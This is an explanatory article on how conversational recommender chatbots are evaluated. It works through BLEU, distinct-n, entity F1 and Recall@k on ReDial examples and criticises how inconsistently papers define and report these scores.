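# BLEU, distinct-n and entity F1 as measures of recommendation chatbots

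## How recommendation chatbots are tested on recorded conversations

A recommendation chatbot is a program that talks with a person and suggests films, books, clothes or other products. Research papers usually call it a conversational recommender system, or CRS. A conventional recommender works mostly from what a person has clicked on or bought, but a chatbot can also use what the person tells it, including why they turned down the last suggestion.

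A chatbot's reply can name a poor item or be badly worded, and researchers score the two separately. They have long used three automatic measures for the text of the reply. BLEU measures how much the wording overlaps with what a human wrote at the same point in the conversation. Distinct-n measures how varied the wording is across many replies. Entity F1 measures whether the reply names the same films, people or genres as the human's. Researchers usually compute all three on recorded conversations between two people, which is much cheaper than recruiting users to talk with the chatbot.

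### Two parts and a switch

Li, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Deep Conversational Recommendations*, set out a two-part design that later systems took as a starting point. One part, the recommender, takes the films that have come up so far, with a guess at whether the user liked each, and gives every film in its catalogue a probability. The other part, the dialogue model, writes the reply one token at a time. A token is normally a word or a punctuation mark, though in this design a whole film title also counts as one. Between the two sits a switch, a small network that estimates at each step how likely the next token is to be an ordinary word and not a film title. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Knowledge-Based Recommender Dialog System*, write the combination like this, with the symbols slightly simplified:

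P(w) = p × P_dialogue(w) + (1 − p) × P_items(w)

Here w is a candidate for the next token, and p is the switch's estimate of the probability that the next token is an ordinary word. The other two probabilities come from the dialogue model and the recommender. Suppose the recommender gives *Halloween* a probability of 0.2. At the start of a sentence, p might be 0.95, so the probability that the title comes next is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. After the words "have you seen", p might drop to 0.1, which raises that probability to 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. In the 2018 design, the recommender's probabilities stay fixed during a reply, so when a title appears depends only on the switch.

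That early recommender used only film titles, so it could not make use of a request for "a good sci-fi movie", as Li and colleagues conceded. KBRD, the system of Chen and colleagues, also picks out genres, actors and directors in the conversation and matches them to DBpedia, a public database of linked facts. The recommender's summary of the user's taste in turn changes the probability of ordinary words in the reply.

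Many recent systems use one language model both to choose the item and to word the reply. In *HGCRS* (Zhang, Liu and Long, 2026), the model first produces a marker for whether this turn recommends anything, then a short code for the item if it does, and then the sentence for the user. Choosing and wording are still separate steps in this system, with separate scores.

### ReDial and OpenDialKG

Li and colleagues also collected ReDial, which remains the most widely used dataset in the field. They paired up workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, with one playing a seeker who described their taste in films and the other playing the recommender. They told each pair to exchange roughly ten messages or more and mention at least four different films, and paid each worker 50 cents per finished conversation. To mention a film, a worker typed an @ sign and picked the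 title from a list, so the data show which film came up and where. Both workers also filled in a form for each film, recording whether the recommender had suggested it, whether the seeker had seen it and whether the seeker liked it.

This produced 10,006 dialogues with 182,150 utterances (messages by either speaker). Li and colleagues give 10,006 as the total, but Kostric and Balog (2026), in *A Standardized Re-evaluation of Conversational Recommender Systems on the ReDial Dataset*, count 10,006 training dialogues plus 1,342 for testing. The dialogues contain 51,699 film mentions, a figure Chen and colleagues mistakenly give as the number of films; Kostric and Balog count 6,486 different films. Messages average 7.6 words, according to *HARPO* (2026), a paper that presents a newer chatbot, so a measure of wording has little text to score in each one.

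*OpenDialKG* (Moon, Shah and colleagues, 2019) contains 15,673 dialogues with 91,209 turns, again between paired crowdworkers. Of these dialogues, 6,429 are film recommendations, 5,891 are book recommendations, and the rest are chat about sport and music. Both workers chose facts to mention from a list drawn from Freebase, a large database of linked facts, and the list changed as new names came up. The data therefore link actors, directors and authors, as well as titles, to database entries, which makes it easier to check the names in a reply.

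### One test case from start to finish

*Limitations of Current Evaluation Practices for Conversational Recommender Systems* (Bernard and Balog, 2025) describes the usual test, called "offline" because no live user takes part. In an example of this test from Chen and colleagues, a user has said hello, the recommender has asked what kind of films they like, and the user answers that they would like a recommendation and really enjoyed *A Nightmare on Elm Street* (1984) when they were younger.

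The tester cuts the recording at that point. Everything before the cut becomes the system's input, and the human recommender's next message is the reference reply: "Oh, you like scary movies? I recently watched *Happy Death Day* (2017)."

Each system then writes its own reply to the same input. The baseline that Chen and colleagues wanted to beat produced "Have you seen *It* (2017)?" KBRD produced "I like horror movies too! Have your seen *Halloween* (1978)?" The error "your" is in the published table, and it matters to any program that compares tokens because "you" and "your" are different tokens.

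A program then scores the reply, usually by comparing it with the reference reply, and the tester moves on to the next user turn in the same recording. The input for that turn contains the human's line about *Happy Death Day*, regardless of what the chatbot wrote, so no user ever reacts to *Halloween*. After the last recording, the tester averages the scores over the test set. Distinct-n is an exception because it needs no reference reply and is calculated from the chatbot's pooled replies.

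Teams also clean the recordings beforehand. Most merge consecutive messages by the same speaker, drop recommender turns that have no conversation before them, and drop films missing from their film database. Kostric and Balog found that, across seven systems, this cleaning left between 78.3 and 95.6 percent of ReDial's test cases, so scores "on ReDial" in two papers may well come from different tests.

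### Recall@k, and why it stops at the ranking

The recommender produces a ranked list of items, which researchers check for the item the human recommended in the recording. Recall@k is the share of cases in which that item is in the top k. Papers commonly report it for k = 1, 10 and 50. Chen and colleagues report 3.0, 16.3 and 33.8 percent for KBRD on ReDial. In more than 80 percent of ReDial cases, the only correct answer is a single film, which Bernard and Balog consider an unrealistic target.

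Repeated films inflate these scores. In 11.83 percent of ReDial's test turns, the human names a film already mentioned in the conversation. Kostric and Balog tried a rule that only recommends films mentioned so far, starting with the most recent. It reached a Recall@1 of 4.3 percent, against 4.9 percent for the best trained systems. When they removed repeated films from the answers, the rule's score dropped to zero and KBRD's fell from 3.3 to 1.7 percent.

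Scores also depend on how many candidates a system ranks. Some papers rank the whole catalogue, while *HARPO* describes ranking 100 films, the right one and 99 drawn at random. A random ordering of 100 films would put the right one in the top 50 half the time, yet the paper reports a Recall@50 below 44 percent for every comparison system on ReDial. These figures don't fit the description and look more like the results of ranking the full catalogue.

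Researchers need separate measures for the text of a reply, because recall@k scores a ranked list and free wording contains no list to search. A good ranking also doesn't guarantee a good reply, since the recommender may put the right film first while the switch keeps titles out of the sentence. Recall@k also usually covers only turns where the human recommended something. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues give the system the human's choice of whether to recommend, to keep the comparison fair with systems that always return a ranked list. They don't score the system's own choice against the recorded one, because the recorded choice is only one of several that might be sensible. For example, in one of their test dialogues the user writes "Thanks. Goodbye" and the recorded recommender suggests another film.

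### The arithmetic behind the text measures

Those measures, and the studies that compare them with human opinion, rest on a few standard quantities. The examples in the table are invented.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Token | A word or punctuation mark | "Great film, thanks!" has five: Great / film / , / thanks / ! |
| n-gram | A run of n consecutive tokens | The same text has four 2-grams, starting with "Great film" |
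| Precision | Correct things named, divided by all things named | A chatbot names four films, and the human named one of them: 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Recall | Correct things named, divided by all things in the reference | The human had named two films, so the chatbot found 1/2 = 0.5 |
| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision P and recall R: 2PR / (P + R) | 2 × 0.25 × 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.33 |
| Macro-average | Score each reply, then average the scores | One reply names one film, correctly; another names four, one of them correct. Precision: (1 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.625 |
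| Micro-average | Pool the counts over all replies, then score once | The same two replies: 2 correct out of 5 = 0.4 |
| Pearson correlation | How closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 to 1 | Four chatbots score 1, 2, 3 and 10, and users rate them 1, 2, 3 and 4: 0.89 |
| Spearman correlation | Pearson correlation of the ranks | The same chatbots: 1, because the order is identical |
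| Kendall correlation | Pairs in the same order minus pairs in opposite order, divided by all pairs | Swap the users' ratings of the top two chatbots: (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67 |

F1 stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a chatbot can't get a high score by listing dozens of films. For values of 0.25 and 0.5, F1 is about 0.33, while a plain average would be 0.375. Changing how precision was averaged across replies moved it from 0.625 to 0.4 on identical replies, and papers don't always state which method they used. *A Template-guided Hybrid Pointer Network for Knowledge-based Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), which covers chatbots that look up facts to complete a task, reports entity F1 as a micro-average over all replies.

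Researchers can later check whether a measure agrees with human ratings by correlating the two, either across single replies (reply-level) or across the average scores of whole systems (system-level). For example, *HARPO* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.71 between its learned relevance score and human ratings of relevance. Squaring 0.71 gives about 0.5, so a straight-line prediction from one set of scores accounts for about half the variation in the other.

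### Which of the three measures papers still report

Kostric and Balog write that the field has moved from matching the recorded replies towards doing well in human ratings of fluency, relevance and informativeness. Papers from 2025 and 2026 only partly support this, because they still report automatic scores.

Distinct-n is the most common of the three measures. *STEP* (2025) and *Multi-Type Context-Aware Conversational Recommender Systems via Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) both report it for 2-, 3- and 4-grams on ReDial and INSPIRED. INSPIRED is a set of 1,001 film conversations with more small talk and persuasion than ReDial. *Interplay* (2026), which trains simulators so that testing doesn't need reference items, still uses distinct-4.

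Papers also report BLEU, often alongside distinct-n. Zhang and colleagues report both measures on ReDial and INSPIRED, as does *LumiCRS* (2025). *HARPO* adds MUSE, a set of 7,000 conversations about fashion. *A Framework for Generating Conversational Recommendation Datasets from Behavioral Interactions* (2025) reports BLEU-4 on three new datasets, together with BERTScore, which compares meaning rather than exact words. *Knowledge Graphs and Pre-trained Language Models enhanced Representation Learning* (2023), however, leaves out BLEU on the grounds that the system's replies were never meant to mirror the recorded ones.

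Papers also differ in the text they score. Zhang and colleagues replace every film title with the same placeholder, in both the replies and the references, before they compute BLEU and distinct-n, so neither score depends on which film a reply names.

Some papers now add ratings by an LLM judge, a large language model asked to grade text. *LumiCRS*, for example, has GPT-4 Turbo grade 1,000 replies. In *Dialogue Generation for Conversational Recommendation Using User Search Interactions and Knowledge Graphs* (2026), machine-generated dialogues got higher average scores for qualities such as fluency and coherence than samples of 100 recorded dialogues from ReDial and INSPIRED. The comparison comes from the team that built the machine-generated dataset, but it still gives some reason to doubt that crowdworkers' messages make ideal references.

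Entity F1 seems to have become rare in work on recommendation chatbots, at least under that name. *BARCOR* (2022) used an F1 score for the items named in replies on ReDial, and *Towards a Unified Conversational Recommendation System* (2023) gave precision, recall and F1 for them. None of the 2025 and 2026 chatbot papers described above does this, though *HARPO* reports an F1 for predictions of the system's internal operations. The most similar current measure is the "knowledge F1" in *Enhancing Target-Guided Proactive Dialogue Systems via Conversational Scenario Modeling and Intent-Keyword Bridging* (2026), which checks the facts in a reply against reference knowledge. That paper reports it alongside BLEU and distinct-n on DuRecDial and DuRecDial 2.0, two other collections of recommendation dialogues.

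## BLEU: overlap with one human's wording

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU ("bilingual evaluation understudy") in 2002 to score machine translations, because having people judge every translation was slow and expensive (*TensorBLEU*, 2025). They designed it to give one score to a whole test set of many sentences, each with several human translations. A recorded conversation has only one reference reply per turn, so a chatbot's BLEU score depends heavily on how one person happened to word each reply.

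### The formula

BLEU-n starts from precision, the share of k-grams in the chatbot's reply that also occur in the reference reply, calculated for every length k from 1 to n. Repetition could inflate this share. The reference reply in the *Nightmare on Elm Street* example contains "you" once, so the reply "you you you you you" would have a 1-gram precision of 5/5. BLEU therefore uses clipping, which counts a repeated k-gram no more often than it occurs in the reference and cuts the precision here to 1/5.

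Let p_k be the clipped precision for length k, c the number of tokens the chatbot wrote and r the number in the reference. Then:

BLEU-n = BP × (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_n)^(1/n)

BP = 1 if c ≥ r, and e^(1 − r/c) if c < r

The nth root of the product is the geometric mean of the precisions. BP is the brevity penalty. Without it, the reply "you like" would get a perfect BLEU-2 in the example, because the reference contains that phrase. The reference has 12 tokens and the reply has 2, so BP is e^(1 − 12/2), or about 0.007. Long replies need no separate penalty because every surplus token already lowers the precision.

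To score a whole test set, the program adds up the matches, k-grams and lengths over all replies, then applies the formula once. Some papers report the score on a scale from 0 to 1, and others multiply it by 100.

### The two replies, scored by hand

The human recommender wrote "Oh, you like scary movies? I recently watched *Happy Death Day* (2017)." The baseline's reply was "Have you seen *It* (2017)?" and KBRD's was "I like horror movies too! Have you seen *Halloween* (1978)?" (corrected here from the published "your" to "you").

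Chen and colleagues treat a film title as one token. If the scoring program does the same, the reference has 12 tokens, the baseline's reply has 5 and KBRD's has 11. The baseline matches the reference on "you" and the question mark, so its precision is 2/5. Its brevity penalty is e^(1 − 12/5), or 0.247, and its BLEU-1 is 0.4 × 0.247 = 0.10. KBRD matches on "I", "like", "movies", "you" and the question mark, so its precision is 5/11. Its brevity penalty is milder, at 0.913, and its BLEU-1 is 0.42.

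KBRD's lead has little to do with recommending. None of the five matches concerns the choice of film, and the one time KBRD and the human clearly meant the same thing, with "horror" and "scary", BLEU counts a miss. The two precisions (0.40 and 0.45) are close, so most of the gap comes from the difference in length. Spelling also affects the score, as KBRD's BLEU-1 drops to 0.33 if "your" is left in.

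BLEU-2 is zero for both replies, because neither contains two neighbouring tokens that also stand side by side in the reference.

### Zeros and smoothing

If any of the precisions is zero, their product is zero. BLEU-4, the usual setting in translation, includes the precision for runs of four tokens. An eight-token reply contains only five such runs, and a three-token reply contains none. Unsmoothed BLEU-4 on a single short reply is therefore usually zero, even if the reply is good. Over a whole test set, some reply nearly always has a match, so zero counts are rare, as Post (2018) notes in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*.

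Smoothing replaces the zeros with small positive numbers. In 2004, Chin-Yew Lin and Franz Josef Och proposed adding one to both the number of matches and the total for n-grams of two tokens or more. Their method is cited in the text-generation library Texar as the source for its smoothed BLEU. With this method, the baseline's 2-gram precision goes from 0/4 to 1/5 and KBRD's from 0/10 to 1/11, giving BLEU-2 scores of 0.07 and 0.19. When neither reply has a matching 2-gram, the shorter one gets the higher smoothed precision, which is awkward in a field where replies are short.

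Other smoothing methods give different scores. SacreBLEU, the scoring program that Post released with the 2018 paper, by default counts the first zero as half a match and the next as a quarter. Chen and Cherry (2014) compare smoothing methods in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. *BLEU Score* (Lee, Li and colleagues), the code for the measure in the Natural Language Toolkit, a popular Python library, defaults to 4-grams and no smoothing for single sentences. A researcher who runs it with these defaults on individual chatbot replies will mostly get scores at or near zero.

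### A shared release year reverses the order

A general-purpose scoring program has no list of films, so it splits "*It* (2017)" into four tokens: the word, two brackets and the year. The reference then has 17 tokens, the baseline's reply has 8 and KBRD's has 14.

The baseline now matches on "you", the question mark, both brackets and "2017", so its 1-gram precision is 5/8. Two of its seven 2-grams also match: the opening bracket followed by "2017", and "2017" followed by the closing bracket. With a brevity penalty of 0.325, its BLEU-2 is 0.325 × √(0.625 × 0.286) = 0.14. KBRD now matches on the brackets too, but 1978 is the wrong year. None of its 13 2-grams match, so its BLEU-2 stays at zero.

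So the baseline moves ahead because *It* and *Happy Death Day* both came out in 2017. "Have you seen *Coco* (2017)?" would get the same score, although a Pixar children's film is an odd suggestion for someone who asked for something like *A Nightmare on Elm Street*.

| How the program treats titles | Score | Baseline | KBRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per title | BLEU-1 | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| One token per title | BLEU-2 | 0 | 0 |
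| One token per title, add-one smoothing | BLEU-2 | 0.07 | 0.19 |
| The same placeholder for every title | BLEU-1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Separate words, brackets and year | BLEU-1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Separate words, brackets and year | BLEU-2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Separate words, brackets and year, add-one smoothing | BLEU-2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

One turn can't show how the two systems would compare over thousands of turns, where some of these accidents will cancel out. The matches for brackets around a film's year won't cancel out, because a chatbot gets them by naming any film in that format whenever the human did the same.

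Sign language translation provides a larger example of the same effect. *Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) discusses glosses, which are written labels for signs. Many end in an asterisk. SacreBLEU's default settings split off the asterisks, which then match one another. One test sentence scored 25.61 out of 100 with the asterisks split off and 10.18 with the glosses left whole. *Code to Comment "Translation"* (2020), which covers programs that write comments for software code, describes a case where changing the tokenisation moved the score by more than 15 points under one version of BLEU and by nearly 40 under another.

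### Placeholders, capitals and software

Zhang and colleagues replace every title with the same placeholder. This stops the years from affecting the score by accident, but it also makes any film match any other. In the example, BLEU-1 rises to 0.15 for the baseline and 0.50 for KBRD, although neither system's response has changed.

Post tested a very similar substitution on one system's translations in twelve language directions, replacing rare words in both the output and the reference with a shared "unknown" token. The English-to-Finnish score rose from 22.2 to 25.4. Post thought researchers could easily make this mistake without noticing, since many systems at the time masked rare words internally. A chatbot paper that uses placeholders does so on purpose, but its scores still aren't comparable with those of a paper that keeps the titles.

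The remaining settings Post compared, such as whether to split compound words, changed the score by 0.5 to 1.8 points depending on the language pair, and by about 1.0 on average. Many of the improvements that papers reported at the time were smaller than that. Ignoring capitals raised the German-to-English score from 31.2 to 32.5 under otherwise identical settings. Once a program lower-cases the text and splits film titles into words, the film *It* matches the pronoun "it", and *Up* and *Her* also match ordinary words.

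Libraries have such choices built in. The BLEU code in LM-Polygraph, a library for estimating how uncertain language models are, lower-cases both texts and removes a final full stop. In the example, this shortens the reference from 12 tokens to 11, so KBRD's reply is no longer shorter than the reference and its BLEU-1 rises from 0.42 to 0.45.

### What a paper has to report

Post mainly recommends that researchers leave the reference text unchanged and let a shared program do all the tokenising. SacreBLEU does this, and *TensorBLEU* describes it as the gold standard for published scores. With each score, SacreBLEU prints a line of settings that researchers can copy into their papers: letter case, number of references, smoothing, test set, tokenisation and software version. Post tried to work out which settings seven well-known translation papers had used, but several didn't give enough detail.

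For recommendation chatbots that line isn't enough. SacreBLEU's default tokeniser splits brackets from years, so a team that wants whole titles has to turn each one into a single code before scoring, and has to say so. A paper should therefore also state:

- whether titles stay as text, become codes for particular films or all become the same placeholder, and whether years remain;
- the largest n, and whether the score pools counts over the test set or averages the scores of single replies;
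- which turns remain after cleaning, since teams drop different parts of ReDial.

The last item has a precedent in translation. Post points out that many researchers didn't know one popular English-German test set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004 sentences. Publishing the chatbot's replies would help more than any description, because other teams could rescore them under their own settings.

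*COLA* (Lin, Wang and Li, 2023) reports BLEU-2 and BLEU-3 for seven recommendation chatbots on ReDial, but not the smoothing or tokenisation used. All the systems were run from one open-source toolkit, CRSLab, so comparisons within the paper's table are more reliable than comparisons with another paper's table. BLEU-2 ranges from 0.014 to 0.026, and the highest score belongs to the paper's own system.

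These scores are very low. On the same scale, the translation system in Post's tests scored between 0.17 and 0.36 with ordinary tokenisation, even though those tests used 4-grams, which are harder to match.

### Why translation suits BLEU better than conversation

BLEU rests on the assumption that a good text shares words with the reference. This is reasonable for translation, because the original sentence fixes the meaning. Two competent translators of a German sentence about having seen a film will both write something close to "I have seen the film". Galley, Brockett and colleagues (2015) write in *deltaBLEU* that BLEU agrees well with human judgement in translation but has had less success elsewhere, because many more outputs are plausible.

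In a conversation, one message rarely determines the next. Gupta, Mehri and colleagues (2019), in *Investigating Evaluation of Open-Domain Dialogue Systems With Human Generated Multiple References*, give the example of a caller who reports a break-in to the emergency services. The recorded reply asks when it happened, but asking whether anyone is hurt would be at least as sensible and would share almost no words with it. *Conversational Recommendation* (2022) raises the same problem for recommendation chatbots, and *RecUserSim* (2025) adds that real users' reactions often differ from the recorded ones.

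The assumption probably fails more at some points in a recommendation dialogue than at others. If the film and a fact about it have already been chosen, only the wording is open, and the task resembles translation. At the start of a conversation, or after "I like scary films", the recommender can ask a question, name a film or mention one they saw last week. In the running example, the human mentioned a film they had seen last week, while the baseline and KBRD both asked a question. Their BLEU scores there depended heavily on whether they produced the same kind of reply as the human.

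### Adding more reference replies

If one reference covers too few of the good replies, collecting more can help, and BLEU already supports multiple references. A k-gram in the reply counts as a match if any reference contains it, up to the highest number of times it appears in a single reference. BLEU sets r to the length of the reference closest in length to the reply.

Suppose a second person had answered the *Nightmare on Elm Street* fan with "Have you seen *The Ring* (2002)?" If each title counts as one token, adding this reference raises the baseline's BLEU-2 from 0 to 0.63 and KBRD's from 0 to 0.33. Both replies now get credit for a normal way of recommending a film. But their ranking depends on whom the researchers asked, since this one extra reference puts the baseline's plainer reply well ahead.

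Galley and colleagues tried to control the quality of the added references. They worked with Twitter conversations and doubted that hired writers could supply good alternatives for something so subjective, so they searched 29 million exchanges for replies to similar messages. They took up to 15 replies for each test case and had five crowdworkers rate how well each one fitted its new context. They then converted the ratings to weights between −1 and +1. "The weather in russia is very cool" got −0.7 as an answer to "aww, i can imagine their disappointment". In the resulting measure, deltaBLEU, each matching n-gram counts with the weight of the best-rated reference that contains it, so an n-gram found only in references with negative weights lowers the score.

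They then compared seven systems in pairs, using batches of 100 replies, to check whether differences in score corresponded to differences in human ratings.

| References | Spearman correlation, BLEU | Spearman correlation, deltaBLEU |
|---|---|---|
| The original reply only | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Plus replies with a weight of at least 0.6 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| Plus all replies found, good and bad | 0.32 | 0.48 |

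Ordinary BLEU got slightly worse when the poor references were added, because it weights all references equally. *REAM#* (2021) presents a method for improving the quality of a reference set, on the grounds that extra references help only if they are good. DeltaBLEU can also use bad replies, but someone has to rate them all first.

Gupta and colleagues asked crowdworkers to write four more replies at each of 6,740 points in the 1,000 test conversations of DailyDialog, a collection of everyday English dialogues. This produced about 27,000 new replies. In a check on 100 contexts, raters found 92 percent of the new replies appropriate, compared with 95 percent of the originals. Gupta and colleagues scored each chatbot reply against whichever reference it matched best. This is stricter than standard BLEU, where a reply can collect matches from several references at once.

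With the extra references, the Spearman correlation between BLEU-2 and human ratings across single replies rose from 0.03 to 0.21. In one case, a customer asks for the bill and the system offers to fetch it. Raters gave this reply full marks, but its BLEU-2 was 0.03 against the recorded reply, "ok, how was everything?", and 0.33 against the full set of references.

They also scored replies written by people. With one reference, the human replies got a lower BLEU-2 than three of the four chatbots, which counts against the score as a measure of quality. With several references, the human replies scored highest, at 0.16 against 0.11 for the best chatbot. That comparison may somewhat overstate the humans' advantage, because their replies came from the same collection as the added references, and each worker had written several replies to the same message. The benefit of adding references levelled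 off at around four to eight per turn.

In *Improving Dialog Evaluation with a Multi-reference Adversarial Dataset and Large Scale Pretraining*, Sai, Mohankumar and colleagues (2020) tested BLEU on the easier task of separating suitable replies from random ones. They collected five suitable replies for each of about 19,000 points in DailyDialog conversations and mixed in replies taken at random from other conversations. Guessing would be right half the time. BLEU-2 was right 58 percent of the time with one reference and 69 percent with four. BLEU-4 went from 51 to 54 percent, hardly better than guessing. They had also chosen the cutoff between high and low scores to favour measures like BLEU. They concluded that such measures aren't reliable for scoring dialogue, whatever the number of references.

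Adding references therefore improves BLEU, but not enough to make it a good measure, at least for single replies. ReDial, OpenDialKG and INSPIRED have only one reference reply per turn. Adding more would take more work than it would for DailyDialog, because a fair set of references would have to vary the films as well as the phrasing.

### Dropping BLEU or keeping it

*Knowledge Graphs and Pre-trained Language Models enhanced Representation Learning*, which presents the chatbot KERL, leaves out BLEU because its aim is not to mirror the recorded replies. It cites three earlier papers on recommendation chatbots as precedent. It instead reports the share of replies that contain an item, distinct-n, and human ratings of fluency and informativeness on replies from 100 test dialogues. *Multi-Type Context-Aware Conversational Recommender Systems via Mixture-of-Experts* makes a similar choice, using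 distinct-n and three human raters.

*Advances and Challenges in Conversational Recommender Systems* (2021) argues that a recommendation chatbot should aim to make the whole conversation succeed rather than to produce the most probable next reply. To recommend better than a crowdworker, a system would have to depart from what the crowdworker wrote, and each departure would lower its BLEU score.

KERL's training, however, fits this reasoning less well. Like most such systems, KERL trains its reply generator to give the recorded reply a higher probability. The aim may be a chatbot that goes beyond the recordings, but they are its only standard of good wording during training. It seems fair to ask how closely its replies follow them, even if nobody wants a perfect match.

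Dropping BLEU also has a drawback, because distinct-n and the share of replies with an item don't compare replies with anything a person wrote. A chatbot could do well on both by producing varied nonsense with film titles in it. Human raters would notice, but a team can't recruit them for every version of a system. The team can easily rerun BLEU each time, and a sudden fall in the score can reveal that a change has broken the output. *A Survey on Conversational Recommender Systems* (2020) argues that BLEU alone is not enough to judge the quality of replies and that researchers should add people's judgements.

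Keeping BLEU on those terms is sensible, provided nobody reads much into small differences. Lin and colleagues report a BLEU-2 of 0.026 for their system and 0.025 for the runner-up, and call their improvements statistically significant. But a significance test only covers chance variation under one set of scoring choices, so it can't show whether the systems would rank the same if film titles were split differently.

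## Distinct-n: variety of wording, and its two incompatible definitions

Chatbots trained on recorded conversations tend to repeat a few replies that fit almost anywhere, which researchers call safe replies. *Rethinking and Refining the Distinct Metric* (Liu, Sabour and colleagues, 2022) gives "I don't know" and "Me too" as examples from general conversation. Film chatbots also use replies such as "I haven't seen that one". BLEU is poor at detecting safe replies because the same phrases appear in many reference replies and so count as matches.

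Jiwei Li and four colleagues introduced distinct-n in 2016 to measure the problem. A program pools every reply a system wrote for the test set, counts the different n-grams and divides by the total number of tokens:

distinct-n per token = different n-grams in all replies / tokens in all replies

Repetition lowers the score because every token adds to the denominator, but an n-gram adds to the numerator only the first time it appears. Li's team divided by the number of tokens so that a system couldn't raise its score just by writing more.

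### Three replies counted by hand

*Improving Conversational Recommender System via Contextual and Time-Aware Modeling* (Wang, Joty and colleagues, 2022) shows several systems' replies at three points in one ReDial conversation. The user likes *The Conjuring* and *Friday the 13th*, then mentions the *Nightmare on Elm Street* series, then enthuses about Johnny Depp. One system, KBRD, first replies "I haven't seen that one. I've heard *Halloween* (1978) was good." Its second reply is the same except for "I have" in place of "I've". It answers the remark about Depp with "I haven't seen that one. I will check it out."

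The human recommender wrote "I liked that one too!", then praised the series for having Depp in it, then named *The Astronaut's Wife* as a favourite. In the table, each film title or contraction counts as one token.

| Replies pooled | Tokens | Different 2-grams | Distinct-2 per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD's first reply | 12 | 11 | 0.92 |
| KBRD's first two | 25 | 14 | 0.56 |
| All three from KBRD | 37 | 19 | 0.51 |
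| All three from the human | 28 | 25 | 0.89 |

KBRD's second reply adds 13 tokens but only three new 2-grams. The human doesn't repeat a single one.

### Scrambled replies score higher

Distinct-n uses neither a reference reply nor the user's message. KBRD would still score 0.51 if it had sent the same three replies to three people asking for comedies.

Replies don't have to make sense to score well either. If someone reversed the word order of KBRD's second reply and jumbled the third so that no pair of adjacent words occurred twice, all 34 2-grams would be different. Distinct-2 would rise to 34/37, or 0.92, which is higher than the human's score. Mistakes can also raise the score. In the earlier example, KBRD wrote "Have your seen" instead of "Have you seen", which replaced two 2-grams that probably appear in dozens of other replies with two rarer ones.

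### Dividing by tokens or by replies

Papers on recommendation chatbots don't agree on what to divide by. Chen and colleagues write only that they use distinct 3-grams and 4-grams "at the sentence level". Wang, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *RecInDial*, divide by the total number of words, but also describe the result as sentence-level. *Knowledge Graphs and Pre-trained Language Models enhanced Representation Learning*, the paper on KERL, divides by the number of sentences, which in practice means replies:

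distinct-n per reply = different n-grams in all replies / number of replies

This score equals distinct-n per token multiplied by the average reply length in tokens, so it can easily exceed 1. For KBRD's three replies it is 19/3, or 6.3. The two versions also respond to length in opposite ways, as in this invented example:

| 1,000 replies | Different 2-grams | Distinct-2 per token | Distinct-2 per reply |
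|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words each | 2,000 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 20 words each | 3,000 | 0.15 | 3.0 |

Longer replies contain more different 2-grams, but this number grows more slowly than the number of words. Longer replies therefore score lower under the definition that divides by the number of words, and higher under the other. If a paper reports "distinct-2" without defining it, readers can't tell whether longer replies raised or lowered the score.

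If the chatbot ends each ten-word reply with "Let me know what you think!", it adds seven tokens per reply and almost no new 2-grams. Its score per token drops from 0.20 to about 0.12, but its score per reply stays at 2.0, because adding text can never lower it, however repetitive the text is.

"Sentence level" could also mean scoring each reply separately and averaging the scores. KBRD's three replies would then get 0.92 and the human's 0.88, because a single reply rarely repeats itself and has n − 1 fewer n-grams than tokens, which lowers the score less for longer replies. This version misses repetition across replies, which distinct-n was supposed to catch. TextBox, a text-generation toolkit, offers both "inter-distinct" and "intra-distinct", names that usually mean across replies and within each reply.

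Software implementations also differ in a smaller way. MindNLP, another toolkit, divides by the number of n-grams instead of the number of tokens. Its example, "The cat The cat on the mat", has seven tokens and six 2-grams, five of them different, so MindNLP gives 5/6, or 0.83, where dividing by tokens would give 0.71. The gap widens for longer n-grams and shorter replies. An eight-token reply has five 4-grams, so its distinct-4 can't exceed 0.63 when divided by tokens, even with no repetition.

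### What the published tables contain

*KECRS* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and the 2022 paper by Wang and colleagues both report distinct-n without a formula. Because the definitions are missing or contradictory, the published scores are the best evidence of what each team calculated.

The table shows distinct-4 on ReDial, with percentages converted to fractions. "ReDial system" is the 2018 chatbot that came with the dataset, KGSF is a 2020 chatbot that draws on two databases of linked facts and words, and Transformer is a standard text generator.

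| New system in the paper | Stated divisor | Transformer | ReDial system | KBRD | KGSF | New system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KBRD (2019) | None | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.45 | – | 0.45 |
| RecInDial (2021) | Words | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.598 |
| KECRS (2021) | None | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| Time-aware model (2022) | None | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.423 | 0.519 | 0.761 |
| KERL (2023) | Sentences | 0.137 | 0.228 | 0.423 | 0.521 | 1.919 |

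A set of replies can't contain more distinct n-grams than tokens, so dividing by the number of tokens never gives a score above 1. KECRS and KERL both report scores above 1, so they can't have divided by tokens.

The time-aware model's score of 0.761 is barely possible if the number of distinct 4-grams was divided by the number of tokens. The three replies printed for this system average about 14 tokens, and a 14-token reply contains 11 4-grams. If replies average that length across the test output, about 97 percent of all 4-grams would have to be different. That is unlikely, because one of the three replies is "I haven't seen that one, but I've heard good things about it", which the system probably uses more than once. The count was much more likely divided by the number of replies.

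*RecInDial* divides by words in its definition of distinct-n, but its scores for the four older systems are identical to those in the 2022 paper, which has the same lead author. Three of them also match the KERL paper, which divides by sentences. A system gets the same score under both definitions only if its replies average one token. So *RecInDial* probably either reports scores per reply, despite its definition, or mixes the two kinds of score in one table. The matching scores agree to the third decimal, which also suggests that the papers took them from a common source, although the KERL paper describes all its baselines as implemented in the toolkit CRSLab.

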